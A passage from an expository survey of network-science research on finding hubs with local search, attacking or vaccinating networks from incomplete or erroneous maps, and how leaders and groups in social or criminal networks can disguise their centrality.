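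To prove that such paths are common, Borgs and colleagues looked at the links each node made to older nodes when it arrived. Each of these links has at least an 8/15 chance of leading to a node that is well connected for its age and is among the older half of the nodes present at the time. Each node makes at least two such links, so the average number of good onward links is at least 16/15. Because this average is above 1, the routes can keep multiplying, as in the test for a giant component. Each node outside the very oldest and very newest then has at least a one in five chance of a good path to the oldest nodes. The path is short because each move along it at least halves the position in the order of arrival.

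The log⁴ n bound is not very informative for networks of ordinary size. For a million nodes, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, log⁴ n is about 36,000, while a simple random walk takes on the order of √n steps, or about 1,000. The bound only drops below √n at around 200 billion nodes. Because it is an upper limit, the search may be much faster in practice.

Frieze and Pegden (2018) later proved a tighter limit in *Looking for vertex number one*. A search can reach the oldest node in slightly more than log n steps while looking at the neighbours of one node at a time. At each node, it moves to a random choice among the m/2 neighbours with the most links. Most of these are older than the current node, and on average each move takes the search to a node whose position in the order of arrival is at most three quarters of the current node's. From the millionth node, about 48 moves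 of that size would reach the first.

Frieze and Pegden need m to be large, and they assume that each node's neighbours are already sorted by degree. Without that sorting, the search would have to look up the degree of every neighbour, and the largest hubs have around √n neighbours.

### When following links fails

The guarantee does not extend to all networks with hubs. Borgs and colleagues describe a branching tree in which every node has at most three links, except for one randomly chosen leaf that has √n further neighbours. In a network of a million nodes, this hub has about 1,000 links and is hidden among roughly half a million leaves.

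Someone with the whole map can walk from the top of the tree to the hub in about 20 steps. A searcher without the map learns nothing about which leaf is the hub until reaching it or one of its neighbours. Jumping to random nodes helps a little, since one node in 1,000 is a neighbour of the hub, but Borgs and colleagues proved that any local search needs on the order of √n steps, about 1,000 here. Replacing the tree's links with longer paths makes the hub hard to find even for searchers who can see many steps ahead, as long as the distance they see grows more slowly than the fourth root of n.

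The difference depends on whether the searcher can use the degrees of nearby nodes to choose which way to go. In a preferential-attachment network, many nodes have a path to the largest hubs on which every node is well connected, whereas in the tree, the nodes on the way to the hub look like all the others. The size of the hub cannot explain the difference, because the largest hub in a preferential-attachment network also has around √n links.

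A search that always picks the best-connected visible node would also be slow to find the bridge between two groups described in the first section, because it would visit every other node in its starting group first.

Even in an arbitrary network, local information can be enough for other tasks, such as choosing a small set of nodes so that every other node neighbours at least one of them. Borgs and colleagues found a local method for this that performs nearly as well as the best practical method with the full map, provided the searcher can see how many new nodes each choice would cover. A searcher who sees only the neighbours' degrees can do very badly. Borgs and colleagues conclude that how much structure a network provider shows has a large effect on what outsiders can do.

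### What each look costs

On a real network, finding out a node's degree can take as long as visiting it. Avrachenkov, Litvak and colleagues (2014), in *Quick Detection of High-degree Entities in Large Directed Networks*, worked with Twitter when it had about a billion registered users and allowed a standard account one data request a minute. Collecting the whole network at that rate would have taken more than 1,900 years. A search that checked the degree of every neighbour could use up all its requests at the first hub it reached.

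Their method avoids this by picking users at random and counting how often each account appears among those they follow. It then looks up the true number of followers for the accounts that appeared most often. With 1,000 requests in total, it identified the 100 most followed accounts with more than 90% precision.

The method works because some accounts are far more popular than others. In a sample of 500 users, an account that 1% of all users follow appears about five times. An account with 1,000 followers out of a billion users has roughly a one in 2,000 chance of appearing at all. The second stage removes accounts that appeared often by luck. When Avrachenkov and colleagues checked only as many candidates as they wanted to keep, 75% of the final list belonged to the true top 100.

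They had no official ranking, so they ran their own method with a million requests and treated the result as the true ranking. They got similar results on a sample of about half a million pages from the Italian web, which they could check completely. The method needed to pick users at random, which was easy because Twitter numbered its accounts. Where this is impossible, an attacker can follow links at random instead. *Quick Detection of Nodes with Large Degrees* (2012) describes a random walk with occasional random jumps that finds many of the top nodes, and the nodes it wrongly includes also have many links.

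### Following links or ranking a partial map

An attacker or health official with an incomplete map can rank the nodes on it or ask people to name their contacts. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated networks of 1,000 people, modelled on a network of people at risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. They deleted a random share of people from the map, chose whom to vaccinate from what remained, and then simulated outbreaks on the full network. Without vaccination, an outbreak infected 58% of people on average.

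| Share vaccinated, by recorded degree | Outbreak, complete map | Outbreak, 80% of people missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 26% |
| 10% | 4% | 24% |

With 80% of people missing from the map, doubling the number of vaccinations hardly helps. Only 200 people remain on it, so vaccinating 100 means vaccinating half of them, whatever their degree. The missing people make vaccination less effective because they distort the ranking and because the vaccination team can't reach them.

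Asking people to name their contacts began to outperform ranking by degree or betweenness once 40% to 80% of people were missing from the map, depending on the network and the number of vaccinations. This happened only when interviewees could name all their contacts, including those not on the map, or when the list of people to interview was complete. Rosenblatt and colleagues also tested a version with gaps in both the list and the reported contacts, which they consider the most realistic for hidden populations. They do not list it among the versions that outperformed ranking.

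The best results came from adding each newly named person to the list of people to interview. On networks with a moderate amount of clustering, this version did as well as or better than asking for names from a complete list, and it improved slightly as more people were missing. Rosenblatt and colleagues think this is because people with many contacts soon join the list, while many people with few contacts stay off it. The advantage disappeared on networks with little clustering. On simulated school friendship networks, which have no large hubs, this version sometimes did worse than using a complete list when the infection spread easily.

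Real social networks often lack very large hubs. Yang, McKhann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient vaccination strategies for epidemic control using network information*, simulated outbreaks on survey data from 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, with 10% of each village vaccinated beforehand. The approximate results below are derived from their published percentages.

| Who gets the vaccine | Villagers contacted | Villagers infected |
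|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 41% |
| Random people | 10% | 28% |
| A contact named by each random person | 20% | 23% |
| Random people with more contacts than the median | About 20% | 21% |
| The best-connected people in the village | Everyone | 9% |

Vaccinating people named by others closes only about a quarter of the gap between random vaccination and vaccination based on ranking everyone on a complete map. Yang and colleagues give the improvement over random vaccination as one sixth in their abstract and as about 11% elsewhere. The two figures agree if the 11% is a share of the outbreak without any vaccine.

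The gain is small because the villagers have fairly similar numbers of contacts. The average is 8.5, with a standard deviation of 6, which gives a κ of about 12.7. A contact reached by following a random link therefore has only about one and a half times as many links as a person chosen at random. In the scale-free network of a million nodes from the first section, κ was around 100.

However, the full survey could be much shorter. When Yang and colleagues limited each villager to naming three contacts, ranking people by the resulting map worked about as well as using the complete one. A person with 20 contacts can name only three, but many of the 20 will still name that person.

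## Which errors in a map protect a network

An attacker or health official may have a map of the whole network that contains mistakes. These errors protect the network mainly when they keep hubs off the list of targets. If the network has very large hubs, the map can lack many of the links, or list many that do not exist, and still show the right targets. Leaving out a single hub, however, can make an attack take ten times as much effort.

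*Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors* (Martin and Niemeyer, 2017) lists six kinds of error, following an earlier classification. A map can lack nodes or links, contain nodes or links that do not exist, record several nodes as one, or record one node as several. Studies of attacks have concentrated on missing nodes, missing links and false links.

### Scattered link errors

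In *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack*, Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues (2014) simulated attacks on networks of 2,500 nodes with an average degree of 4. Some networks were evenly connected and others were scale-free with γ of about 2.06. They made a faulty copy of each true network by deleting a random share of the links and adding false links between random pairs of nodes. The attacker repeatedly ranked the nodes on the faulty copy and removed the top one from both networks. The researchers then measured the giant component of the true network, averaging over 50 networks of each type.

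The three rankings were degree, betweenness and dynamical importance. A node's dynamical importance is the fall in the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix when that node is removed. This eigenvalue reflects routes of every length, not only the shortest ones.

With 25% of the links missing from the map and the same number of false ones added, attacks on the scale-free networks worked almost as well as with a perfect map. Melchionna and colleagues then deleted 75% of the links from the map and added as many false links as there were true ones. These larger errors made little difference until the giant component had shrunk to about half of the network. After that they slowed the attack, but it still needed far fewer removals than an attack on an evenly connected network.

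Random errors leave hubs at the top of the ranking because hubs have far more links than other nodes. If 75% of the links are missing from the map, a hub with 400 links still shows about 100, while a node with ten shows two or three. If false links double the total, each node gains about four, and the chance that any of the 2,500 nodes gains 15 or more is only about one in twenty, so ordinary nodes stay far below the hubs.

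An evenly connected network has no such gap. Take a node with eight links and another with six. If each link has a 25% chance of being absent from the map, the map reverses their order about one time in ten and shows a tie about one time in six. These errors make removing nodes in the map's order more like removing them at random. Melchionna and colleagues found that betweenness and dynamical importance still clearly outperformed degree in these networks with 25% of the links missing and 25% false, even though rankings that use the whole map might be expected to suffer most from its errors.

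Missing links did more harm to these attacks than the same number of false links. Part of the reason is visible in the degrees. If δ is the share of links missing and α is the number of false links divided by the number of true ones, the correlation between a node's true degree and its degree on the map is about

(1 − δ) / √(1 − δ + α)

The correlation is 0.71 with half the links missing and no false ones, and 0.82 with half as many false links as true ones and none missing. Both kinds of error add noise to a node's link count, but missing links also remove some of the evidence. At 25% the correlations are close, 0.87 for missing links and 0.89 for false ones, so something else probably contributes. A likely cause is that a map with too few links splits into pieces before the real network does, and the attacker then has to choose among pieces that are still joined in reality.

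Melchionna and colleagues concluded that when researchers infer a network from noisy data, as they do with the gene networks used to look for cancer treatments, they should accept weaker evidence for a link if the network has no hubs. In that case, including some false links is better than leaving out true ones.

### Where the ranking does change

Errors reorder the middle of the ranking even in a scale-free network. *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors* (Platig, Ott and Girvan, 2013) compared true and faulty rankings without simulating an attack. In scale-free networks, the correlation between them stayed high until about 70% of the links were missing. But the overlap between the true and faulty lists of the top 10% of nodes fell substantially in both scale-free and evenly connected networks.

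The two findings are compatible because the correlation depends heavily on a few huge hubs, while the top 10% of 2,500 nodes includes many with only nine or ten links. This also fits the results of Melchionna and colleagues. Removing the largest hubs is enough to do the first half of the damage, but doing the rest requires removing the nodes whose order the errors have mixed up.

Map errors also protect some networks with hubs more than others. Otsuka and Tsugawa (2019), in *Robustness of network attack strategies against node sampling and link errors*, repeated the experiment on four networks. One consisted of 22,963 of the separately run networks that make up the Internet, and its largest hubs are extremely well connected. Adding 30% false links to the map and deleting 30% of the true ones hardly affected attacks on this network. The same errors weakened attacks on a file-sharing network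 and a scale-free model, both of which have smaller hubs, and on a network whose nodes link only to others nearby.

Otsuka and Tsugawa also tested collective influence, a ranking that multiplies a node's number of links by the total number held by nodes a set number of steps away. It beat degree when the map was complete. With many errors, the advantage largely disappeared, because the ranking also depends on links further from the node, any of which may be wrong. Martin and Niemeyer found degree the most reliable of five rankings on small, evenly connected networks. The more elaborate rankings in Melchionna and colleagues' experiments held up better, so simple methods do not always work best on a bad map.

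### Leaving out a hub

Some surveys miss hubs for systematic reasons. For example, Platig and colleagues point out that networks built from mobile phone records may lack institutional numbers that many people call.

*On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* tests the simplest case, in which the attacker removes nodes in order of degree but skips the largest hub. This raises f_c from 2.7% to 30% on the Internet map of 6,470 nodes, and from 14% to 21% on the scale-free model with 10,000 nodes. In the later version of the work, Xiao and colleagues give 28.7% instead of 30%, and 20% instead of 21%.

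The difference between the two networks comes from the size of their largest hubs. The largest hub on the Internet map has 1,458 links, which connect it directly to more than a fifth of all nodes. The largest hub in the model has 386, which connect it to less than 4%.

Much of the jump on the Internet map follows from the definition of collapse. Xiao and colleagues used a limit of 5%, which is 323 nodes on this map. Even if only the hub and its neighbours remained, the attacker would have to remove more than 1,130 of those neighbours, about 18% of the network, to get below that limit. In the model, the hub and its neighbours make up less than 5% of the network, and there the hub delays the collapse by holding together pieces that would otherwise have separated.

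The surviving hub also keeps routes fairly short until the collapse, whereas in a full-knowledge attack they lengthen much earlier.

Xiao and colleagues also simulated an attacker who removed the top 1% of nodes but missed half of the next 3%, which were medium-sized hubs. In the model, the attacker missed 150 nodes with 12 to 23 links each, and f_c rose to 26%, higher than when the attacker missed the largest hub. Together, those 150 nodes had at least 1,800 links, compared with the largest hub's 386. On the Internet map, missing 97 nodes with 10 to 40 links each protected the network less than missing the largest hub.

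Medium-sized nodes are harder to identify than the largest hubs, so attackers are more likely to miss them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that defenders may sometimes do better to protect or hide these nodes than the largest hubs.

However, a hub that links mostly to other hubs does not protect the network when an attacker leaves it alone, because it becomes isolated once those other hubs are removed. Xiao and colleagues lowered f_c from 14% to 11% in the model and from 2.7% to 2.1% on the Internet map by skipping such hubs. An attacker needs a very accurate map to know which hubs to skip.

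These simulations also assume that a hub missing from the list stays missing throughout the attack. But an attacker who can see the neighbours of removed nodes would probably soon notice a node linked to more than a fifth of the network.

### How many hidden nodes are enough

An attacker usually misses more than one node, and may miss them at random. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *A Robustness Model of Complex Networks with Tunable Attack Information Parameter*, concluded that hiding a small random share of the nodes can save a scale-free network from collapse. They also found that an attacker who detects only a small share of the nodes can destroy such a network if hubs are the most likely to be detected.

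The first of these results follows from the test for a giant component. Suppose that a share h of the nodes never appears on the map, that chance decides which ones, and that the attacker cannot strike a node without having it on the map. The most the attacker can do is remove every visible node. What remains is the same as after a random failure of a share 1 − h of the nodes. Each onward link has a chance h of leading to a hidden node, so a giant component survives when

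h(κ − 1) > 1

The smallest protective share is therefore 1/(κ − 1), which is also one minus the f_c for random failure.

| Network | κ | Hidden share that preserves a giant component |
|---|---|---|
| Every node has three links | 3 | Above 50% |
| Evenly connected, average degree 4 | 5 | Above 25% |
| Random-failure threshold of 0.95 | 21 | Above 5% |
| Scale-free, γ = 2.5, a million nodes | About 100 | Above 1% |

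The third row is close to what researchers have estimated for real networks. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review article, puts the predicted threshold for random failure at around 0.95 for all the networks it compares. The test and these shares apply to networks wired at random. *Clarifying How Degree Entropies and Degree-Degree Correlations Relate to Network Robustness* (2021) estimates the threshold for other networks by simulation.

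A network that survives in this sense may still have lost most of its nodes. If 6% of the nodes are hidden and the attacker removes all the others, the giant component contains at most 6% of the original network. The result matters more in practice for an attacker with a limited number of strikes. Someone with a perfect map of the network in the last row can break it up by removing about 6% of the nodes, but someone whose map lacks a random few per cent may be unable to break it up however many mapped nodes they remove.

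The 1% in the last row is also too optimistic for any single network. About half of κ in that network comes from the seven or eight largest hubs. If 2% of the nodes are hidden at random, there is only about a one in seven chance that they include any of these hubs. Without these hubs, κ is about 50, and 0.02 × 49 is just short of the 1 needed to hold the hidden nodes together. A hidden share of a little over 3% is more realistic, because 32,000 hidden nodes will typically include a hub with about 1,000 links, which is enough to connect the others.

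An attacker may also be able to hit hidden nodes without knowing anything about their links. Li, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Attack Strategy in Random Scale-Free Networks Based on Incomplete Information*, studied an attacker who can strike both the known and the unknown part of a network. The attacker does best to concentrate on the known part when strikes are few, and to direct a larger share at the unknown part when there are more, despite having to choose targets there blindly.

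### Why a little knowledge can be both enough and not enough

These results appear to contradict those of Gallos and colleagues, who found that an attacker with only a weak preference for hubs could break up scale-free networks. But their attacker picks nodes at random, with hubs more likely to be chosen, and so is almost certain to hit the largest hubs eventually. When nodes are hidden at random, by contrast, every node has at least a chance h of surviving, however many links it has.

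If some hubs escape regardless of their size, the largest hubs keep their weight in the test, and h(κ − 1) grows with the size of a scale-free network whose γ is between 2 and 3. An attacker who knows nearly every node can therefore fail. One who knows little about the hubs can still succeed, as long as the largest ones are the hardest to miss.

Otsuka and Tsugawa's experiments on sampled maps support this explanation. They gave the attacker a map of only some of the nodes and the links between them, then removed the nodes with the most recorded links. When they picked the mapped nodes at random, the attack became far less effective on all four networks. A random 30% sample of nodes misses any given hub 70% of the time.

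They also built maps by following links outward from a starting node, and by repeatedly adding the node with the most links to those already on the map. On the Internet map, attacks based on samples of this kind were nearly as effective as attacks based on a complete map when the samples covered at least 30% of the nodes. These methods find hubs early, so the nodes they miss are mostly minor. Link-following samples weakened the attack considerably on the scale-free model and the network of nearby nodes, though less than random samples did.

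Even when the map includes every node, it matters how an error affects the hubs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Attack Robustness of Scale-Free Networks Based on Grey Information*, modelled an attacker who knows every node, but only imprecisely, and found that less precision can make scale-free networks much more robust. The results for scattered link errors differ because those errors leave a hub's apparent degree roughly in proportion to its true degree, while imprecise information about nodes can place a particular hub far down the attacker's list of targets.

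*Robustness of scale-free networks under attack with tunable grey information* (2011) finds that robustness is more sensitive to errors that make a node look less important than to errors that make it look more important. This is probably because an attacker who underrates a hub leaves it intact, while overrating a minor node wastes only one strike.

### Missing people and wrong links in criminal networks

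Police who want to break up a criminal organisation usually have incomplete records of its members and their contacts. In *Garbage in Garbage out*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested how much these gaps matter, using four networks that researchers had reconstructed mainly from court evidence such as tapped calls, meetings and joint arrests.

| Network | People | Links | Average links per person |
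|---|---|---|---|
| London youth gang | 54 | 315 | 11.7 |
| 'Ndrangheta (Italian mafia) | 139 | 1,470 | 21.2 |
| New York cocaine ring | 28 | 40 | 2.9 |
| Madrid train bombers | 17 | 63 | 7.4 |

The researchers ranked people using nine methods, including degree, betweenness, collective influence and FINDER, a neural network that had learned by trial and error to break up small artificial networks. For each ranking, they removed people one at a time in order and plotted the size of the largest remaining piece against the share of people removed. A smaller area under this curve means a more effective attack. If everyone in a network knew everyone else, each removal would shrink the largest piece by only one person, and the area would be 0.5. On complete data, the area averaged across the methods was 0.108 for the cocaine ring and 0.332 for the 'Ndrangheta network.

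Yeung and colleagues then hid a random share of the people from the attacker and ran 1,000 simulations for each method and each level of missing data. The area rose almost linearly as they hid more people. On the 'Ndrangheta network, each further 10% added about 0.07. Yeung and colleagues concluded that 20% missing data can severely impair even the leading methods, and that breaking up the London and 'Ndrangheta networks would require nearly complete knowledge of them.

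The hidden-share test gives a rough idea of why. κ is at least the average degree, so when 20% of the members are hidden, h(κ − 1) is at least 4 in the 'Ndrangheta network and at least 2 in the London gang. In both networks, the hidden members alone would have enough links to each other to form a connected group. The test is only approximate for networks this small and tightly clustered.

The cocaine ring depended on its best-connected member, who had about 24 of the 40 links, judging from its published statistics. That leaves only 16 links among the other 27 people, too few to connect them all, so removing that member breaks up the network. But a map that lacks a random fifth of the members will omit that person one time in five. Yeung and colleagues found centralised networks such as this one easier to attack than the others, even when data were missing.

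In the tests of wrong links, everyone stayed on the map while links were added, deleted or moved. One wrong link per person made very little difference. Two per person increased the area by about 0.06 for the cocaine ring but only 0.006 for the London gang. Two errors are a larger share of the record for someone with three contacts than for someone with twelve. More errors did not always make the attack less effective.

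These experiments treat the published networks as accurate, although the police records behind them almost certainly have gaps. The experiments also hide people from the attacker at random. If careful leaders are harder to detect than their subordinates, the real gaps would weaken an attack more than the simulated ones do.

Missing people made less difference in Rosenblatt and colleagues' vaccination experiments, described earlier, partly because the experiments measured the size of outbreaks and not whether the network stayed connected. Otsuka and Tsugawa compared the two measures and found that errors and sampling mattered less for vaccination than for breaking up the network. The giant component shows how far an infection could spread in the worst case, but many outbreaks end before reaching all of it.

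### Maps drawn from a few viewpoints

Errors in a map of a real network often depend on where the measurements started. For years, researchers mapped the Internet mainly with traceroute, a tool that sends packets towards an address and records the routers they pass through. Each trace follows something close to the shortest route, so a map that combines many traces from a few starting points includes the links on those routes and misses many others.

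*Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions* shows that a map traced from a single source has a pattern of links resembling that of a scale-free network, even when the real network is evenly connected and has no true hubs. The share of nodes with k recorded links falls in proportion to 1/k, up to about the network's average degree.

The distortion comes from the order in which the traces reach the nodes. When they reach a node near the source, most of its neighbours are still unvisited, so nearly all its links are recorded. By the time they reach a distant node, other routes have already reached its neighbours, and only one or two of its links are recorded. A tree of shortest routes from one source contains about half of the links in a network with an average degree of 4, but only about 2% in a network with an average degree of 100.

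Traceroute maps can also misrepresent networks that do have hubs. *Accuracy and Scaling Phenomena in Internet Mapping* finds that sampling from a few sources can significantly underestimate the exponent γ, especially in networks with many more links than nodes. This makes hubs seem larger and more numerous than they are. *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* tries to understand the bias by predicting how a given network would look after sampling, because no alternative method was technically feasible when the paper appeared.

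Whether a map's bias hinders an attacker depends on whether the network has hubs. In an evenly connected network, a map from one source shows false hubs and ranks nodes partly by how close they are to the observer. Removing nodes in that order makes the attack more like random failure. In a network with very large hubs, the same bias helps the attacker find them. Otsuka and Tsugawa found that following links outward in such a network gives a good list of targets.

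Researchers have also disagreed about where the Internet's hubs are. Xiao and colleagues report that Doyle and others argued in 2005 that the best-connected routers are usually at the edge of the network, where they serve large numbers of low-capacity connections. Removing one would cut off its users but not bring down the Internet. A map that records only links can therefore correctly identify the best-connected router but give the wrong impression of its importance. Many researchers, however, consider scale-free models reasonably accurate for maps of the organisations that run the Internet.

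Xiao and colleagues add that, for many purposes, the part of the Internet that traceroute can detect matters most, because packets from the starting points can reliably reach it.

### Filling in missing links

An attacker who knows that some links are missing from the map can make matters worse by guessing them at random. Martin and Niemeyer give the example of a star, in which every outer node links only to the centre. If the map of a 100-node star is missing ten links, it shows 4,861 unlinked pairs, of which only ten are linked in the real network. Nearly every random addition would join two outer nodes that have no connection.

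Link prediction uses the known links to make better guesses. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient network disintegration under incomplete information*, used a method called resource allocation. It scores each unlinked pair by their shared neighbours and gives more weight to neighbours with few links:

score(x, y) = Σ 1/k_z, summed over every node z linked to both x and y

Two people score one half for a shared acquaintance who has two contacts, and one hundredth for one who has 100.

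A small example in the paper shows how this can help. In a network of five nodes, E has four links; B, C and D have three each; and A links only to E. The map lacks the three links among C, D and E. B looks like the best target on the map because it has three links there, but removing B leaves the other four nodes connected. Suppose a prediction method adds three links and gets two right, those from E to C and D. E now has four links on the map, and removing E cuts off A.

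Tan and colleagues removed a share of the links from maps of simulated scale-free networks, added links between the highest-scoring pairs of nodes, and attacked nodes in order of their new degrees. The best number of links to add fell sharply as more links were missing. The right-hand column below converts their results to a share of the true number of links.

| Links missing from the map | Best number of links to add |
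|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 70% | None |

When less than about 24% of the links were missing, the attack guided by the repaired map needed fewer removals than the same attack with complete information. This benefit disappeared when about 60% were missing, because predictions from so little information are mostly wrong.

In the first row, the attacker adds almost eight times as many links as are missing, so at least 87% of the additions must be false. Tan and colleagues compare the result to a caricature, which exaggerates the features that matter. Well-connected nodes share neighbours with many others, so the predictions probably add links mainly to nodes that already have many. Platig and colleagues found that adding false links in this way, in proportion to a node's true degree, makes the ranking more accurate in evenly connected networks. An attack can work better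 with a repaired map than with the true one because removing nodes in order of degree is not the best possible attack, and a distorted ranking can happen to give a better one.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern on four real networks: political blogs, American air routes, a Florida food web and jazz musicians who had played together. To calculate f_c, they counted a network as collapsed when κ fell below 2 and did not check the giant component. That test is least reliable on networks with many tight clusters, as all four of these have, so these results are weaker evidence than the simulations.

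*Disrupting Terrorist Networks Based on Link Prediction* applies the method to the network of the September 11 hijackers and reports large improvements with up to 40% of the information missing. *Efficient network disruption under imperfect information* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends this work to maps that also contain false links.

An attacker would need to know roughly how many links are missing to decide how many to add, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually unknown. Martin and Niemeyer estimate how reliable a ranking is without seeing the true network. They damage the map again in the way they think the survey damaged it, and measure how much the ranking changes. This worked well in many of their tests, including on real networks, but it too requires an assumption about the kind and amount of error.

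Tan and colleagues also assume that every node is on the map. Their method can restore a hub when the map omits many of its links, but it cannot add a hub that the survey missed, and leaving a hub off the map protects a network more than any other error.

Wang, Li and Pu found in *Robustness of link prediction under network attacks* (2018) that removing a small, well-chosen share of links can significantly reduce the accuracy of common link prediction methods. Waniek, Rahwan and Vorobeychik point out that members of gangs and terrorist groups have a reason to manipulate the links others can observe.

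## How networks hide their hubs on purpose

Most of the errors described so far are accidental, but a network's members and operators also have a reason to create them, since leaving even one hub off the attacker's map can protect the network. They can give an important node fewer links, or change only what outsiders see.

Both methods have drawbacks. A leader who gives up contacts may lose influence, and a data store that is hard for intruders to reach is also slow for staff to use. A false map can mislead the network's defenders as well as its attackers.

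### Lowering a leader's ranking

*Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) examines how a person can avoid standing out in a network analysis without losing influence. That person might be an ordinary user protecting their privacy, an activist living under a repressive government, or a terrorist evading the police. The analyst ranks people by degree, betweenness or closeness, which is higher for people with a shorter average distance to everyone else. The person hiding can add or remove a limited number of links.

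Waniek and colleagues measured influence with two standard models. In the independent cascade model, each newly influenced person gets one chance to influence each contact, with a fixed probability of success. In the linear threshold model, a person is influenced once enough of their contacts have been. A leader's influence is the average number of people reached when the spread starts from the leader alone.

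ROAM ("remove one, add many") has two steps. The leader cuts the link to one contact, then introduces that person to several of the leader's other contacts. Simulations suggested that the leader should drop the best-connected contact and introduce that person to the contacts with the fewest links. The leader therefore needs to know only their own contacts and how many links each one has.

Suppose L leads a group of eight people. L is linked to A, B, C, D and E, A is also linked to F and G, and there are no other links. In one round of ROAM, L cuts the link to A and introduces A to B and C, which changes three links. With a budget of five changes, L can also introduce A to D and E.

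| | Before | A meets B and C | A meets B, C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| L's links | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| A's links | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Links of B and C | 1 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| Links of D and E | 1 each | 1 each | 2 each |
| L's betweenness | 86% | 55% | 14% |
| A's betweenness | 52% | 55% | 67% |
| People L influences, at 15% per contact | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| People L influences, at 50% per contact | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

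After the smaller change, L and A have equivalent positions. Each is linked to B, C and two people with no other contacts, so no one can identify the leader with a ranking based only on the map. After the larger change, A looks like the leader.

The last two rows use the independent cascade model. If contacts rarely persuade one another, L loses influence by giving up a direct link, and the extra introductions recover only part of the loss. If contacts persuade one another half the time, the introductions create so many indirect routes that L ends up with more influence than before.

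ROAM can't raise a person's degree, closeness or betweenness. Dropping a contact is the only way to reduce their degree, and it never raises the other two measures. The introductions replace the direct link with two-step routes, which can't raise closeness or betweenness above its starting level.

Waniek and colleagues tested ROAM on three terrorist networks, samples of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and randomly generated networks. In each network they hid the person who ranked highest across the three measures, in repeated rounds with a budget of two, three or four links. The person's ranking fell, and fell further with larger budgets. The effect on influence varied with the network and the model, but with a budget of four, influence held steady or rose in four of six cases. On a published map of the September 11 hijackers' network, two rounds could disguise the leading position of Mohamed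 Atta, one of the ringleaders.

### How hard it is to find the best disguise

ROAM is not guaranteed to find the best disguise. Finding the best one is easy for degree, because the leader cuts as many links as the budget allows. Waniek and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for closeness and betweenness, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Winning back lost influence with the fewest new links is also NP-complete, under both models of influence. Finding the best disguise would also require a map of the whole network, and the disguise might involve links between people the leader has never met.

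Dey and Medya (2019), in *Covert Networks*, showed how much the difficulty of hiding depends on the measure. They studied a different version of the problem, in which several leaders keep all their contacts and hide by having their followers form new links with each other. The leaders succeed when a set number of followers rank at least as high as every leader. Even hiding from a ranking by degree is NP-complete in this version, because the planner has to choose followers who need more links and can get them from one another.

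For degree, though, Dey and Medya found a fast method that never adds more than twice the minimum number of links. Roughly, the factor is two because each new link has two ends. If the chosen followers are short of S links in total, they need at least S/2 new ones, and adding a separate link for each missing one takes S. In tests on simulated networks, their method almost always came close to the minimum. They also proved that the problem can be solved quickly when no leader has more than some fixed number of links.

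Core centrality is much harder to evade. A person has a core number of 3 if they belong to a group in which everyone has at least three links to others in the group, but to no group in which everyone has at least four. The centre of a star with 100 outer nodes has a degree of 100 but a core number of only 1, because each of its neighbours has a single link. Giving a follower more contacts may therefore not raise the follower's core number unless those contacts are well connected too.

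Dey and Medya proved that hiding from core centrality is NP-complete even when every leader has a core number of 3. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee a result within about ln n times the minimum number of links, where n is the number of people, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution. For a million people, ln n is about 14.

These proofs concern the worst cases and the best possible disguise, so they offer police or other analysts little reassurance. A leader needs only a disguise that is good enough, and leaders who can design a network from the start have an easier task. Waniek and others later designed such a network, the captain network, to give leaders low rankings by degree, closeness and betweenness while keeping their influence high. Dey and Medya showed that it also hides leaders from core centrality.

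### Hiding a whole group

Group degree measures how important a group is as a whole, for example a circle of leaders or several banks acting together. It is the share of outsiders who have a link to at least one member. An outsider who knows three members is counted once, whereas adding up the members' individual scores would count that outsider three times.

Waniek and Rahwan (2023), in *Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures*, studied how groups can hide by cutting links. New links involving members can't help, because they can only raise the group's score. The best cuts for lowering group degree are quick to find. Group degree counts the outsiders linked to at least one member, so the group should first cut off the outsiders who have the fewest links to it. Hiding from group closeness or group betweenness is NP-complete.

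The tests of this strategy used simulated networks of 5,000 nodes with an average degree of 10, and four real networks, including two of traders on Bitcoin platforms. The groups had 50 members and cut 50 links. The strategy designed for degree also worked fairly well against the other measures, although it uses only information the members have themselves. Cutting links between members, which needs no cooperation from outsiders, usually did worse than cutting random links.

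In networks of 200 nodes, Waniek and Rahwan could check every possible set of cuts. The degree strategy usually achieved between 50% and 100% of the largest possible reduction, except for closeness in scale-free networks. Hiding was easier in small, sparse networks. It made little difference whether the members formed one tight circle, several cells or a scattered set.

The groups were still quite visible. Fifty members scattered at random through a network with an average degree of 10 have links to roughly 470 outsiders, most of whom know only one member. Cutting 50 links therefore reduces the group's outside contacts by only about a tenth. The experiments measured how far the group's scores fell but did not test whether the group could still do its work with fewer contacts.

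A group may also want to hide its existence. Community-detection programs look for sets of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. Waniek and colleagues proposed that members cut some of their links to each other and form new ones with outsiders. They tested this against seven programs with varying success, and it was least effective against Infomap. They describe the new links as fake because they serve only as camouflage, whereas the links that members cut had a purpose.

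### When hiding a leader also strengthens the network

ROAM changes real contacts, so it can also change how well a network survives an attack. In the eight-person example, if L is removed before ROAM is applied, the largest group still connected has three people. After either version of ROAM, removing L or A leaves at least five people connected.

Yeung and colleagues tested this effect on the criminal networks from the previous section, using the same measure of damage, in which a larger area means a less effective attack. ROAM made attacks much less effective on the two centralised networks, the New York cocaine ring and the Madrid bombers, when it ran for at least eight rounds with a budget of at least six links per round. The increase in area ranged from a negligible 0.003 to 0.15, which is more than the cocaine ring's original average.

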